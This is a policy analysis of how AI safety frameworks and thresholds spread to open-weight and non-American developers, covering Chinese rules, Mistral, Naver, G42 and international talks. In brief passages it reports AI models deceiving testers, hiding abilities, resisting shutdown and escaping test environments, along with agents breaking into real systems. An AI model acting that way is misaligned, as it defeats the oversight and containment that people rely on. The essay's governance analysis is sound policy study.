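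Every developer can justify its release by pointing to other developers' models, so risk can build up over many releases. Suppose each new open model may be up to 2 points more dangerous than the best one available, and everyone agrees that a model 20 points above today's would be unacceptable. Ten releases could reach that level, and each developer could truthfully say that it had added only 2 points. Wallace and colleagues warn of this problem in their own approach and say that developers should also consider absolute risk.

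Moonshot's figures show that a relative standard can permit a large increase in capability. The company says it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The cuts also moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's open model to below it. The release therefore met Moonshot's standard, although K3.1 Pro's hacking score was well over twice K3's. The same standard will allow stronger open models when closed labs release stronger ones.

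Comparing an open model with closed ones also understates the open model's marginal risk. The government testers turned off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure what the models could do, but the public uses those models with the safeguards on. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the assessment. An open model can therefore give attackers more practical help than an equally capable closed model, though the difference shrinks if attackers can get past the closed model's filters.

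The marginal-risk argument can still hold for a particular release. A developer that withholds a model when a comparable one is freely available gives up the benefits of release and prevents little harm. But developers need to pair the argument with a fixed limit, as OpenAI did with its High threshold. Without one, it has the same weakness as the clauses that let closed labs lower their safeguards when a competitor does.

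### Culture or technical fit

The Future of Life Institute gave Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Z.ai and the French company Mistral an F for risk assessment in 2026. All four have released open-weight models, but openness does not explain the grades. The institute looked mainly at tests for dangerous abilities, trials with human novices, and outside checks before release. A developer can do all of these before releasing the weights, and OpenAI did several of them for gpt-oss.

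A company that releases its model weights can't ban a user who runs the model at home, and it would be wrong to blame the company's culture for that. One of the institute's indicators for current harms is whether a company protects its safeguards from retraining. An open developer will struggle to do this however much it cares about safety, because research on safeguards that survive retraining is still at an early stage.

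The four F grades don't prove that the developers are indifferent to safety. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not return the institute's survey, and may have run tests they never described. Some open developers may also lack the money or specialists for a worst-case test. Government testers can provide some of that help, as they did for K3, so a company that refuses it has less excuse than one that was never offered it.

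Moonshot's motives are unclear. The US government was pressuring the company over its chips and training data, and China had proposed restricting exports of AI hacking tools a week before the launch. But Moonshot must have begun removing the security material earlier, since the model was already trained when China made its proposal. This is some evidence that people at the company wanted the safeguard for its own sake, or at least anticipated the pressure.

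A better test of culture would be how a developer responds to a bad result between the hosted launch and the release of the weights. Moonshot left 12 days between the two and had publicly promised a date. A tester who found a serious problem on the eleventh day would have been asking managers to break that promise, much as a worker at Van Nuys who stopped the line put the production target at risk. If a developer postponed or cancelled an open release because of such a finding, that would be stronger evidence than any framework that it had internalized safety practices.

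## Chinese developers

In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. An industry alliance guided by China's industry ministry led the effort, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the same ministry, announced the commitments. At the Seoul summit seven months earlier, only one Chinese company, Zhipu (now Z.ai), had signed that summit's commitments, although the organizers had approached others.

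*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) found similar and sometimes identical wording in the two texts and concluded that the Seoul text had probably inspired the Chinese one.

| Subject | Chinese commitments | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking the company's own models to find severe threats | Yes | Yes |
| Openness about what models can and can't do | Yes | Yes |
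| Teams or structures responsible for safety | Yes | Yes |
| Safety research, and using AI on global problems | Yes | Yes |
| Security of data and critical infrastructure | Detailed | Less complete |
| Safety measures for open-source projects | A specific line | No such line |
| Levels of risk a company must not exceed | No | Yes |
| Steps to take when a model reaches those levels | No | Yes, including not developing or releasing it |

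The Chinese text leaves out the promise to decide in advance how much risk is too much and to hold back any model that exceeds that limit. This promise could be the most burdensome for a company. The Seoul text has nothing specific on open models, although its thresholds are harder to apply once the weights are public.

The missing thresholds fit the prediction that burdensome measures spread less than easy ones, but Singer suggests a more specific reason. The Chinese government had damaged confidence with a crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic and now wanted to show that it welcomed AI. Red lines could have looked like more overregulation.

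Singer also explains that China wrote its own text instead of encouraging companies to sign the foreign one because a policy idea lasts longer in China if people can trace it to Chinese roots. For this reason, the government often launches a domestic version before joining an international effort. Toyota did something similar in California when it presented small work groups as sports teams.

Signing in 2024 may have meant more than the mild wording suggests, because companies had reason to expect that regulators might later enforce something similar. The same industry alliance had produced a voluntary pledge in 2019 and 2020 that became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

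### What regulators already check

A company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Guidance issued in 2024 by the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, sets out the test. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank covering 31 risks, such as banned political content and discrimination, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a separate set of questions it should refuse.

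Critics want numerical thresholds like these from American labs, but these thresholds apply to what a model says. A model could pass every question and still find flaws in a power company's software if someone retrained it or rephrased the request.

China's regulator could extend its checks without a new law. Inspectors already collect information on training data, algorithms and safety controls, according to Compliance Week. New standards could require companies to disclose models' advanced hacking and autonomous abilities in the same filing, and to report changes after they retrain a model or connect it to new tools. American labs wrote detailed capability tests before any regulator could inspect the labs, but China has not given its inspectors such tests to enforce.

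Webster (2026) observes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese rules are strongest for services hosted in China, especially on censorship and monitoring. The rules don't govern how someone in another country uses a downloaded model.

Other parts of the law add little on severe risks. China added a clause on AI to its Cybersecurity Law instead of passing a separate AI law, but the newsletter *AI Safety in China* reports that the clause creates no new binding duties for developers. Courts may put some pressure on developers after harm occurs. Yablonskaya (2026) reports in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that the Supreme People's Court holds providers of AI software liable only if they were at fault, but that under the official commentary, developers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous.

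### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 also publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding guide for the whole industry, and released version 2.0 in September 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the internet regulator guided the work and that the framework could preview technical standards and perhaps regulations. It found that version 2.0 went much further than the first on open-source models and catastrophic risks. Version 2.0 lists loss of control over AI as a risk, recommends circuit breakers under human authority, and grades systems by how intelligent they are and how widely people use them.

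A third version followed in September 2026. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that deceive their testers, hide their abilities, resist being shut down, or break out of a test environment into real systems. It warns that AI may start to improve itself faster than people can predict or control. It says that users can remove or weaken the safety mechanisms of open models and that nobody can repair every copy. It also criticizes closed models, because their makers set the safety rules alone and outsiders can hardly audit them.

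Much of the guide resembles an American lab's framework. But it also calls innovation the first priority and asks people to study shared guidelines for catastrophic risks, which suggests that China doesn't yet have any.

Version 3.0 may still influence companies. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), compared Version 3.0 to a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. Some of its advice may also become more formal. In May 2026, a TC260 working group discussed 16 proposed national standards on AI safety, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

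It is less clear how much China's leaders worry about the dangers the guide lists. *AI Safety in China* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the risk unlikely in the near term. Xi Jinping mentioned AI "loss of control" in a speech in July 2026, apparently for the first time, but DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* doubts that he meant what foreign safety researchers mean. Translation adds to the uncertainty because Mandarin generally uses one word for both "safety" and "security". A Chinese official and an American researcher could agree that AI must be safe while the official is thinking of censorship and the researcher of an engineered virus.

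### A Chinese framework with red lines

The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is China's closest counterpart to the AI safety institutes of other countries. It is a network of existing universities, laboratories and think tanks, and developers don't need its approval to release a model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) sees it as a sign that ideas about AI safety can spread between political systems while taking different forms.

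One of the network's members has produced a framework much closer to the American ones. In July 2025, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, published a framework for managing frontier risks. It sorts models into three zones. Models in the green zone can go into ordinary use with monitoring, while those in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and controlled release. If a model crosses a red line into the red zone, its developer should suspend development, release or both. The Chinese commitments of 2024 contain no comparable provisions.

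The laboratory then tested recent models from several companies. None crossed a red line, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the testers could not rule out the yellow zone for most models on biological and chemical risks. The laboratory trains its own open models, so it has used the framework as a developer, but it also helped write it. Its experience doesn't show whether the framework would work for a company that had no part in writing it and had a product to sell.

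Concordia AI also runs a platform that monitors models from outside. In August 2026, its *AI Safety in China* reported that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. An outside monitor can embarrass a company by publishing such results, but it cannot stop a release.

### The grades of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek

None of the three Chinese companies in the Future of Life Institute's index had published a safety framework by June 2026. One of them, Z.ai, had promised in Seoul two years earlier to publish one.

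| Area | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F |
| Current harms | C− | C− | D− |
| Safety frameworks | D− | D− | F |
| Existential safety | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | F | D− | F |
| Information sharing | D | D | D− |
| **Overall** | **D−** | **D−** | **F** |
| **Score out of 4.3** | **0.88** | **0.87** | **0.47** |

The index's experts wrote that each company's rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment" rather than leadership of its own. They called leaving existential safety entirely to the government "complete passivity". But they credited Z.ai with being more open than its Chinese peers and building some safety research into its products, and Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

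Z.ai and Alibaba got their best grades in current harms, which includes tests of whether a model resists misuse and behaves acceptably. Both beat Meta in that area. DeepSeek got a D− in current harms and in information sharing, and an F in everything else. Current harms is the area closest to what Chinese regulators test. The law requires much less on dangerous capabilities, where all three companies failed. This pattern supports the prediction that companies do most where somebody can inspect and penalize them.

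Z.ai and Alibaba also scored higher overall than xAI, which had published a framework. But the top four companies were all American, and all the Chinese companies scored below a D.

The index's staff tried to be fair by giving the seven experts a summary of Chinese regulation, and one of the experts, Yi Zeng, works in Beijing. But the evidence was mostly public, so a test that a company had reported only to a regulator would have earned little credit. Z.ai may have done more than its grade reflects. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), Z.ai said the version of its flagship model that it released was the same one that went through the final round of safety evaluations. Z.ai therefore claims to run such evaluations, but its answer doesn't show what they cover.

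### Two releases after the index

In August 2026, Z.ai found that its new model, GLM-5.3, was very good at discovering and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Z.ai released them after an evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organizations to register to use their models most capable of such attacks, and that restriction lasts longer than two weeks.

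The company delayed even though it had received an F for risk assessment and had published no framework, so the lack of a framework doesn't prove that a company will never wait. But the delay was short, and the state may have encouraged it. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) cites a report from early July that the Ministry of Commerce had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models.

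Moonshot, which the index doesn't cover, went further in October by cutting some of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. Its stated limit on the hacking ability of its open models works as a rough threshold, but *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) presents this as an aim the company announced at a launch. To turn that aim into a framework, Moonshot would need to say which tests determine whether a model exceeds the limit, who reads the results and what happens if a model fails.

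Larger companies are changing too. In October, Concordia AI reported that ByteDance had set up a new safety department. As at GM, the important question is whether its staff will have any power over releases.

### "A Western lens"

Chinese industry insiders had already answered this kind of criticism before the index came out. In February 2026, The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism* reported their view that Chinese companies reduce risks in their own way and should not be judged through a Western lens.

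NUMMI put job security into a union contract while Toyota left it mostly unspoken in Japan, and both arrangements gave workers a reason to share ideas. Similarly, a Chinese company might not need to publish a framework if regulators made sure that it tested its models and held back dangerous ones. That depends on whether Chinese arrangements ensure both for each of the main risks.

| Risk | What Chinese rules and guidance do | What outsiders would need to see |
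|---|---|---|
| Banned or offensive content | Require tests and registration before a public service opens | Little more, since this is not a frontier risk |
| Help with cyberattacks | Name the risk; draft export controls would restrict some tools | Results for each model, with and without its safeguards |
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Discuss it, without a required capability test | Whether specialists tried to draw out the model's full ability |
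| Loss of control | Name the risk and recommend circuit breakers | Who can stop a model, and a record of drills or actual stops |

On this evidence, the rules do not yet serve the same function as a frontier framework, though they serve a different one thoroughly. The guidance covers many of the right dangers, but companies are free to ignore it. Official discussion also has gaps. China's white paper on arms control raised the risk of AI helping with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses, but *AI Safety in China* found nothing in it on AI and biological weapons or on cyber misuse.

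State-affiliated testing could fill some of the gaps. In July 2025, CAICT rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT put only four in its two safest categories and nine at medium risk. It has kept most of its reported results anonymous, which may make companies more willing to take part. The Michigan hospitals also compared their own rates with anonymous figures. But customers and foreign governments can't use an anonymous result to decide whether to trust a particular model.

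Chinese sources also weaken the complaint that Chinese developers are judged by Western standards. The state think tank that ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority found that most of the coding models it tested lacked enough protection against misuse for cyberattacks. The Shanghai framework sets red lines, and Framework 3.0 describes deception and loss of control in as much detail as many foreign documents. A company with no published tests for severe risks would fall short even if it were measured only against these Chinese sources.

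Chinese scholars have proposed a closer equivalent. Cheung and Wang describe a plan by Chen Bing of Nankai University for three tiers of control. Developers of basic open models would only have to file with the regulator. Frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls, and the most sensitive models would in principle stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants the state to bar developers from publishing any weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. These are still proposals, but such rules would amount to capability thresholds set by the state, which a company could not delete when a competitor got ahead. The draft export controls of October 2026 are narrower. They would ban exports of technology that generates malware and restrict tools that search for software flaws.

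### Is it culture?

Chinese AI companies differ on whether to publish weights, the decision that affects safeguards most, which suggests that Chinese culture doesn't explain how they handle risk. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, while DeepSeek and Moonshot release the weights of theirs. Alibaba kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 closed, then released the weights of its top model again with Qwen 3.8. According to Cheung and Wang, Chinese media described a disagreement inside Alibaba between engineers who wanted to release everything and managers who cared more about paid access.

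Business incentives explain these choices better. Alibaba can earn money by running its models on its own huge cloud service. A start-up with few chips struggles to serve users while training its next model, so it gains more from the attention an open release brings. Li Zixuan, Z.ai's head of product, also said that a Chinese company has to be open to get into the American market, where people "just don't accept your API" (access to a model on the company's servers). This strategy may not last, since *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) describes it as uncertain whether open models will be profitable in the long run.

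A shortage of computing power adds to the pressure. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that China had only 5 percent of America's computing power. In 2025, the four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI, about nine times as much as their Chinese counterparts. Thorough safety tests also need chips, which a company with too few must divert from training or from serving paying customers. This could weaken testing, but the link has not been established because no one has published figures on how often it happens.

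Being behind also gives Chinese officials a reason to wait. Several Chinese experts told Webster that American labs will probably encounter new dangers first, which would give China time to react. Waiting makes sense if the gap is long and the American labs report what they find, but Webster puts the gap at about six months. Signs of danger may also be hard to recognize in a model that nobody has tested for them. And a developer that has already published a model's weights can't withdraw the model after a warning.

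A Zhipu engineer told Cheung and Wang that releasing weights changes little, because few people have the computers to run the largest models on a scale that would threaten China, and the United States already has better models. This argument is less reassuring about well-funded groups than about ordinary criminals, and it offers less reassurance to countries other than China and the United States.

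Companies also have a legal reason to leave frontier risks to the state. Webster has no doubt that the Chinese government could stop a company from publishing weights. If officials can forbid a release and have not, managers may feel that the decision is no longer theirs. The index's experts call this passivity, but it is also a predictable response to a powerful regulator that tests for things other than frontier risks.

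Distrust of American motives makes foreign safety practices harder to accept. Framework 3.0 lists export controls by "individual countries" among the risks to AI supply chains, and it also discusses models escaping human control. A Chinese developer could easily see an American proposal for capability limits as another way to protect an American lead. Workers at Van Nuys similarly distrusted a team system from a company that had spent years threatening to close their plant.

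Culture may still matter inside the companies, such as in whether a junior researcher will tell a senior manager that a model isn't ready. The index's experts found no clear channel for whistleblowers at any of the three companies. But company documents are a poor substitute for watching and interviewing staff, which is how the NUMMI and hospital researchers learned about such habits. On the present evidence, law, money and chips explain more of what outsiders can observe than culture does.

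### What the US–China talks could carry across

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a dialogue on AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* found no joint statement, project or set of rules. On 1 June, the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, welcomed cooperation but attached conditions, according to Trivium China's *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026).

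The two governments held the first dialogue in September, around the time of a second summit in Washington. Reports differ on what that summit achieved. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes an agreement to set up a channel. Mills' *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026) describes only a decision to keep talking and to discuss how to notify each other about incidents.

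Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI at the third summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened its restrictions on AI chips just before the meeting. Trump spoke against global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither side has explained how that would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

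Incident notification is the most promising of these ideas. *AI Safety in China* summarizes a warning from Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Both governments want to avoid that, and neither would have to reveal how its models work or slow down to make a warning call. They would first have to agree on what counts as an incident. English hospitals shared written definitions but still counted infections differently, and these governments have barely begun to agree on definitions. They have agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but their leaders discussed the subject in Shenzhen without defining the term.

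Testing methods could also transfer between countries, possibly without a summit. American and British government testers assessed Kimi K3 before Moonshot released its weights. If Chinese testers did the same with American models and both sides compared methods, each could learn things that published frameworks leave out. Testers would have to withhold some details, because the best way to draw out a model's hacking ability is also useful to an attacker.

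Thresholds and pauses will be much harder to transfer. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders' support produces only "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and act on the results. The lack of a process also affects American companies, which say they would support a pause only if Chinese developers verifiably stopped too. A hotline can't provide that verification, so American companies could keep going without breaking their word.

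## Developers in Europe, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates

Mistral in France, Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates all signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, promising to publish safety frameworks. Naver published a framework of its own design a month later. G42 followed in early 2025 with one close to the American pattern. Mistral still had not published one by June 2026, although it works under a more demanding law than the other two.

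The companies' home countries don't explain which of them kept the promise. Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, also signed in Seoul, but neither is among the twelve companies that METR counted in December 2025. South Korea and the Emirates each had one other signatory, and both of those are on the list.

### What the European Code requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe, wherever they are based. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, sets out one way of meeting those duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company may ignore the Code if it can show another way that it complies with the Act.

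The duties began on 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could start enforcing them a year later by demanding information or by accessing or recalling models. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Code's safety chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Mistral's newest large model, Large 4, probably qualifies. Mistral says it trained the model on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. If each chip performed 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its peak, the cluster performed about 3.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> a day, enough to pass the threshold in about a month.

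The chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* resembles an American framework but adds a regulator. A company that signs it writes a framework, looks for severe risks, tests its models and goes ahead only if it decides the risks are acceptable. According to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, every signatory has to cover four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Each signatory also has to give the European Commission's AI Office its framework and a report on each model.

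Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, so a company whose model has passed every tier must define a new one. This rule addresses a problem Anthropic had when its models began to pass its quick tests of biological knowledge.

Signatories to the chapter even agree to promote a "healthy risk culture". The suggested signs of one include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. The results would give the AI Office some evidence about internalization, even if a company ran the survey for show.

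A signatory doesn't have to publish its whole framework. The Code calls for a public summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks, so a company with no framework on its website may still have given one to the AI Office.

Writing the document is the easiest part. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a free template, based mainly on the Code, with blanks for the company to fill in. METR also offers a French version. Any developer could have a plausible framework within days.

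### Mistral's last place

Mistral signed the Code, as did most of the big American developers. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. Whether a company signed had little connection with its score in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index.

| Company | Signed the Code | Index score out of 4.3 |
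|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, through Google | 2.01 |
| Meta | No | 1.32 |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | 0.65 |
| Mistral | Yes | 0.33 |

Mistral came last of the nine companies in the index, with an F in every area except information sharing, where it got a D−. The index gives credit for signing the Code in that same area. Meta, which did not sign, scored four times as high as Mistral.

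The index's evidence stops at 3 June 2026, two months before the Commission could enforce the rules, so the scores reflect a period when a company could neglect the Code without risking a fine. They don't show that European law doesn't work. Mistral also didn't return the institute's survey, so a framework that it had given only to the AI Office would have earned it little credit. Secrecy can't fully explain Mistral's score, though, because the experts also criticized its weak results on safety benchmarks, which outsiders can run themselves.

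The experts also complained that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI, and at times dismiss them, instead of explaining how they would control a dangerous model.

In June 2026 Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, accused American rivals of "marketing based on fear" (franceinfo, *Solidifier des monopoles*, 2026). He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic want regulation to stop competitors from catching up. In September, the day after OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra for failing to meet its safety standards, he called the American safety debate "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors" (Constantin, *'A cover for the negligence'*, 2026).

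Mensch has a point about negligence. Several American labs' agents had broken into real systems that year, and better containment might have stopped them. He accepts that agents with many tools can do unexpected things, and says Mistral gives its business customers systems for monitoring agents. This safety practice suits a company whose customers run its models themselves, but it does nothing about someone who downloads a model to misuse it.

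Mensch's suspicion of his rivals' motives is also reasonable, since rules can protect established companies, but it is a poor reason for having no thresholds. A company that thinks the danger is exaggerated could set a threshold, show that its model is well below it, and then release the model. Mensch also says that the American labs' lead is "not extremely large" and that Mistral's next generation will close much of the gap. If he is right, Mistral will soon have models about as dangerous as those his rivals worry about.

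### The release of Large 4

Mistral's conduct in October 2026 was better than its grade suggests. On 6 October, it offered a preview of Large 4 on its own servers and promised to release the weights by the end of the month. In the meantime, cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities tried to find dangerous behaviour in the model. Mistral gave them a version with fewer restrictions and stronger hacking abilities.

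The tests had two weaknesses. Mistral had announced the deadline before it had the results, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it was still changing the model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that three more weeks of training raised the model's scores in coding and cyber defence before the weights came out on 29 October. Anyone who tested the model in the first week therefore tested a weaker version than the public received.

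Mistral argues that safeguards can do harm. In one test, a model must reproduce a real software flaw and then repair it. Large 4 scored 82 percent, the highest of any model, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused. Defenders often have to prove that a flaw is real before anyone will fix it, and a hospital under attack can't wait for a model's maker to approve its request.

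This is a good argument for giving defenders a capable model, but a weaker one for giving everyone the weights, because attackers can also use the ability to reproduce flaws. Closed labs can serve defenders by checking who they are, as Mistral did for three weeks before it opened the model to everyone.

### Naver's own design

Naver runs South Korea's largest search engine and trains its own language models. Its framework contains five of METR's nine elements. It lacks capability thresholds, protection of model weights, conditions for halting development and a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities.

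Some of Naver's safety policy is recognizably borrowed from Anthropic's. Anthropic's first policy called for tests every three months, or sooner if the effective computing power behind a model grew fourfold. Naver aims to test every three months, or sooner if performance grows sixfold. Anthropic later extended its interval to six months, so Naver's is now stricter. Naver could not have learned from Anthropic's first policy how hard Anthropic's staff would find the three-month schedule.

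Naver treats loss of control and misuse separately instead of setting capability thresholds. It relies on the regular tests for loss of control. For misuse, it asks whether a system has a general or a special purpose and how much it needs safety guardrails. Depending on the answers, Naver may release the system and monitor it, limit it to authorized users, or hold it back until it has added safeguards.

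This could serve the same function as a threshold, since it also links a judgement about danger to a decision about release. It suits a company that builds AI into its own shopping, search and business services, because the company knows what each system is for. It works less well for a general-purpose model, which people may use in ways Naver never planned. Without a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities, Naver's staff might also underestimate how much a system needs guardrails.

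Naver's framework is weaker than the American ones in some respects but not all. Naver and xAI are the only two of the twelve companies for which METR lists loss of control, by that name, as a concern. But Naver altered or left out the parts that determine whether anyone notices a dangerous model, and kept surrounding practices such as oversight and updates, whereas Toyota kept the core of its system at NUMMI and adapted the rest.

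A company with smaller models could decide that detailed thresholds can wait because catastrophic abilities are a distant problem. That would be sensible if it tested this assumption each time it trained a bigger model.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, adds legal duties. The most relevant apply to developers of the largest systems, which are defined by criteria that include using at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training. These developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. Other duties cover labels on AI-generated content and "high-impact" uses such as medicine and hiring.

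The Act looks too weak to change much at Naver soon. A developer with a cluster like Mistral's would need about ten months of continuous training to reach the limit. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government said it would hold off on fines for at least the first year. A general duty to assess risk also doesn't require Naver to add the capability thresholds its framework lacks.

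### G42's close copy

G42 is an Abu Dhabi technology group that builds data centres and trains models, including some for Arabic. Its framework is the only one from outside the United States with all nine of METR's elements.

Its threshold for biological weapons shows how close the resemblance is.

| Framework | Help for people with little skill | Help with something new |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A novice with a basic technical background can create a known threat | An expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat (a separate, higher tier) |
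| Magic, an American coding company | A non-expert can make a viable pandemic agent | An expert can make a new biological threat |
| G42 | Someone with only introductory biology experience gets help developing a weapon | The model helps design new weapons that could do much more damage |

G42's wording is closest to Magic's, which also puts both cases under one threshold. Read literally, G42's first case is slightly harder to meet than Anthropic's, which covers people with an undergraduate science degree, because a model might help a biology graduate without being able to help a beginner. The gap may not matter in practice, since a physics graduate could know only introductory biology.

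A framework can contain every element and still cover fewer dangers. G42's initial list has two, biological threats and hacking, while Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also cover models that could automate AI research. G42 also promises to develop safety measures for biological design tools, which are specialized models for tasks such as designing proteins. METR does not quote a similar promise from the American frameworks. It may be a sensible local addition, because an affiliated health-care company of G42 does large-scale genome sequencing.

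G42 also put a Frontier AI Governance Board in charge, made up of the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. People in these jobs don't normally have launch deadlines to meet, which should make the board more willing to deliver bad news. Its members would still need the power to stop a release that the chief executive wanted. Creating the board goes slightly further than adopting written rules, but test results for a particular model, an outside audit or a release that the board had delayed would be much better evidence that G42 follows its rules.

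G42 had strong reasons to write a framework that Americans would recognize. It depends on American chips, which it can import only with the US government's permission. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board, under an agreement that included assurances to the US and UAE governments about safe and secure AI. Ten months later, G42 and Microsoft each published a framework containing all nine elements. G42 may have genuinely learned from its partner, wanted to reassure a supplier, or both. Kostova and Roth would expect a mixture, because a unit that depends on a powerful outsider has a reason to comply whatever its staff believe.

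### Law, adaptation or copying?

On paper, the close copy is the most complete, the local design is second, and the company under the strictest law is last. This order is consistent with Jensen and Szulanski's finding that adaptation makes transfer harder. But even if the route made no difference, chance would produce this order one time in six.

The routes of transfer also overlap. G42 copied safety practices closely while depending on American suppliers, so outside pressure may explain results that seem to come from copying. Naver both borrowed and adapted practices. Mistral releases its strongest models for download, which makes several of the usual rules harder to apply and gives the company a commercial reason to dislike them.

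Conduct may not follow the same order. Mistral had no published framework in June, yet in October it let state authorities test its best model before releasing the weights. The timing is consistent with the law having an effect, because Large 4, a major release, came soon after the Commission gained its powers. But Moonshot had let American and British government testers examine Kimi K3 in July, when no European regulator was pressing it to. By then, models that could find thousands of software flaws had alarmed governments, which may have influenced both companies.

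Law therefore remains the least tested of the three routes. A fair test would be how Mistral responds when the AI Office objects to a model report. If Mistral delayed a release in response, the Code would have affected a release decision, which neither Naver's nor G42's document has been shown to do. If the AI Office accepted a thin report without comment, other signatories would learn that they could do the same.

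### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries, ten companies and four civil society groups as signatories, and says others could still join. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out one of the companies, Sakana AI.

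Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the declaration on frontier risk, while the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. Neither list includes Naver, G42 or their governments. Mensch's company, Mistral, signed less than six weeks after he had called the American debate a cover for negligence. This may show that Mistral objects less to safety rules when they come from Europe, or only that this declaration required little of it.

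The firmest promises are to disclose models' abilities and known risks, and to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training. The shutdown promise covers only operations "within their control", which for Mistral means its own servers and not the copies of Large 4 that other people run. The signatories will support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They acknowledge that users can strip out an open model's safeguards, but don't promise any specific action to address this.

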